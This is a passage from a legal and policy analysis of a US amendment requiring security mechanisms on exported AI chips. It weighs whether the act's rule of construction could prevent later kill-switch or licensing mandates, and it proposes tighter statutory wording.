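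The clause has much less effect on the power to require stronger mechanisms later. It concerns what the act directs, and the act says only that the Secretary "may" use that power, so the clause has little to limit. The July 2025 draft contained the same clause but directed the Secretary to require any mechanism that seemed appropriate, which gave the clause more to limit. When the drafters later changed "shall" to "may", they made the act milder but also removed most of the clause's protection against later additions.

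A chipmaker's lawyer could reasonably reply that Congress named kill switches explicitly, and a court might find it strange if the Secretary could impose them through a different part of the same act. The lawyer could also argue that the main requirement is for a mechanism that can verify whether a chip has been diverted, so any improvement to it must still check for diversion, which a kill switch does not do.

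But the government's lawyer could point to other words in the amendment. It allows the Secretary to require enhanced mechanisms or "additional mechanisms", and the study that precedes them must examine any method the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use", which offline licensing is meant to do. Both readings are plausible, so the clause gives a buyer some reassurance but not a guarantee.

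It might also be difficult to get a court to settle the question. The amendment adopts the administrative procedures of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US law on exports of this kind. Section 1762 of that law exempts decisions from most of the usual rules for challenging federal agencies in court, so a chipmaker would have to rely on narrower grounds.

### What the Secretary could add later

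The June amendment sets deadlines, not starting dates, so the Secretary could move faster. If the president signed it on 31 December 2026, the latest dates would be:

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Report on which mechanisms to require | 29 July 2027 |
| First requirement and final rule | End of 2027 |
| First study of enhanced mechanisms | End of 2028 |
| Last of the annual studies | End of 2031 |
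| Requirement based on the last study | End of 2033 |

The current administration's term ends in January 2029. Later administrations would probably make most of the decisions about enhanced mechanisms, and assurances from today's officials would not bind them.

Two other safeguards in the amendment are weaker than they sound. When developing requirements for enhanced mechanisms, the Secretary must "prioritize mitigation of confidentiality and cybersecurity risk". This duty concerns how to design a mechanism and does not oblige the Secretary to reject a risky one. The rule of construction refers to mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The word "meaningfully", which was not in the July 2025 draft, gives the Secretary room to accept a small loss of security.

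The safeguard on hardware is narrower still. Under the June amendment, nothing directs the Secretary to mandate a *location verification* mechanism that requires physical changes to a chip. Petrie's security blocks would require such changes, but this safeguard would not cover them because they check licences instead of locations. The earlier July draft referred to any "hardware-based" location check. The newer wording suits supporters of pings better, because a check that uses a key already inside the chip could count as hardware-based without requiring new hardware.

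The Secretary might be able to get chipmakers to add more controls without requiring them. The amendment calls for incentives for the whole industry to adopt chip security mechanisms, and for recommendations on relaxing export controls for products that have them. A future Secretary could offer a chipmaker access to a market closed by export controls if it added a licence check. The chipmaker would be free to refuse, but its shareholders might press it to accept if the market were worth billions of dollars.

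Export-control law also gives the department leverage outside the act. Companies already need a licence to export advanced AI chips, and the Congressional Budget Office notes that there is no presumption of approval. An official could therefore signal to companies that applications for chips with a certain feature are more likely to be approved. The June amendment would not prevent this, because it leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact.

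The enhancement clause requires each study to estimate the cost of defeating a mechanism on a large scale, and to assess its effect on performance and whether it could introduce new vulnerabilities. Both sides should welcome this part of the clause. Nobody has published reliable figures of this kind for AI chips. The Secretary must deliver the results in unclassified form but may put some of them in a classified annex, where outside researchers could not check them.

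### Signs that the controls would grow

Foster's licensing bill, planned for 2027, is the clearest evidence that supporters of the act want to go further than it does. Infobae reports that each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting, presumably to a network. Ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, an Israeli report, describes an active licence as a condition for running the chip at all. The difference matters because a rule about connecting might not affect a chip that works alone or in a sealed data centre.

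The plan Foster described to Reuters in 2025 already included both tracking and licensing. Licensing was therefore not a reaction to tracking having failed, although Ynet presents it as a response to the limits of pings. The act contains the tracking part of his plan, which could win wide support, and he is now returning to licensing.

This makes it hard to dismiss the fear of expansion as a slippery-slope argument. But the expansion would happen openly, because Foster needs a new law and his colleagues would have to vote for it. The unanimous committee vote in March was for a bill that left licensing out, so it is little guide to whether a licensing bill would pass.

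His prospects are uncertain. The Korea Times expected the Democrats, his party, to control the House from January 2027. But the Trump administration had not endorsed even the milder act, and a licensing bill would probably meet more resistance from chipmakers. Eastland reports that in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led the lobbying that removed the Gain AI Act from the defence bill. The act would have given American companies first claim on AI chips before manufacturers could sell them to China.

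The Commerce Department's conduct suggests what a regulator might do without a new law. In November 2026, it began to enforce its rules on remote access to chips in overseas data centres. The Standard describes a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the department authority over this activity. CBS News reported that Nvidia is following the new rules and said it supports legislation to give them explicit authority. The department therefore used its existing powers before Congress had clearly extended them, and it might also interpret "additional mechanisms" broadly.

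Supporters also describe the act's aims more broadly than its text. *Action Alert* (2026), from FDD Action, an advocacy group that lobbied for the bill, says it would require measures to "detect and prevent smuggling". Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, praised it for "denying our adversaries access to computing power". A location check cannot deny them access to chips that someone has already smuggled. If legislators expect it to and it does not, licensing is the obvious next demand.

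The register of chips could also have new uses. Rehman wants it to be compulsory partly because it could later help verify an international treaty on AI. That use might be worthwhile, but companies would have supplied the information for a different purpose. The June amendment does not specify how long the department may keep the records or restrict their use to smuggling cases.

### The complaint that the act is too weak

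Rehman, who has no legal training and wants much tighter control of AI, thinks the act does too little and too slowly. The first mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2027. If the Secretary took the full two years to study stronger ones and another two to require them, those might not arrive until about the end of 2030. A company could buy a chip today, use it for most of its working life and sell it before then.

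Rehman also objects that the audits are only "periodic". An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can bring in borrowed machines or hide incriminating ones, so inspections need to be random or at very short notice. The criticism is sensible, as the dummy servers described by the Washington Examiner show, but the act does not rule out surprise visits, and the department could require them in its regulations.

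The June amendment is weaker than the version Rehman criticised. The committee's text required the Secretary to make companies report chips that a check could not account for, but under the amendment the final rule "may" include this requirement. The Standard reported in December that the act would require chipmakers to track their chips and notify the government of suspected diversion. Under the June wording, a chipmaker might not have to do either, because its customers could rely on audits and the Secretary could leave out the reporting rule.

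The Secretary could also waive the requirements, but only after finding that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that existing export-control powers have not adequately addressed competition from foreign chips without such mechanisms. Congress would get at least 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. The July 2025 draft set the notice period at seven days.

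Weakening the act may not reduce the risk that its mandate will expand. If smuggling continues after companies have spent several years on audits and paperwork, Foster can say that Congress tried the mild approach and it failed. Chipmakers that want to avoid licensing therefore have some reason to make location checks work.

### Wording that would bind a regulator

Small changes to the rule of construction would alter its effect considerably:

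| Wording | What it means for the Secretary |
|---|---|
| "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to require" a kill switch | Need not require one |
| "Nothing in this section authorizes the Secretary to require" a kill switch | Cannot use this act to require one, but could look for the power in another law |
| "Notwithstanding any other provision of law, the Secretary may not require" a kill switch | Cannot use any existing law to require one |

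Only the last version is a real ban, and it would still leave gaps. The act does not define "kill switch", so a Secretary could claim that a licence that expires is something else. Drafters could avoid this by describing what the feature does. They could also cover pressure through export licences and incentives. A clause that did all this might read:

> Notwithstanding any other provision of law, the Secretary may not require, or make any licence or other benefit conditional on, a feature that allows anyone other than the operator to stop, slow or restrict a chip, whether by sending a command or by withholding an authorisation.

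The enhancement clause would need to match. Congress could delete "additional mechanisms" and "unauthorized use", and allow only changes that make it easier to detect diversion. It could let companies challenge in an ordinary court any rule that went further. It could also forbid using the register for anything other than export enforcement and set a date for deleting old records.

A ban on conditional benefits would deprive supporters of licensing of the bargain Petrie suggested, in which customers who cannot buy chips now could buy licensed ones. It would forbid the deal even if both the chipmaker and the customer wanted it. Congress could make an exception for customers who would otherwise get no chips, while still protecting those who can already buy them. But a Secretary could exploit that exception by first cutting off a country's supply and then offering to restore it with a licence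 check attached, so the exception would have to apply only to restrictions that existed when the act passed.

Congress could change even the strictest wording, and one sentence in the next defence bill would be enough to repeal the ban. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.
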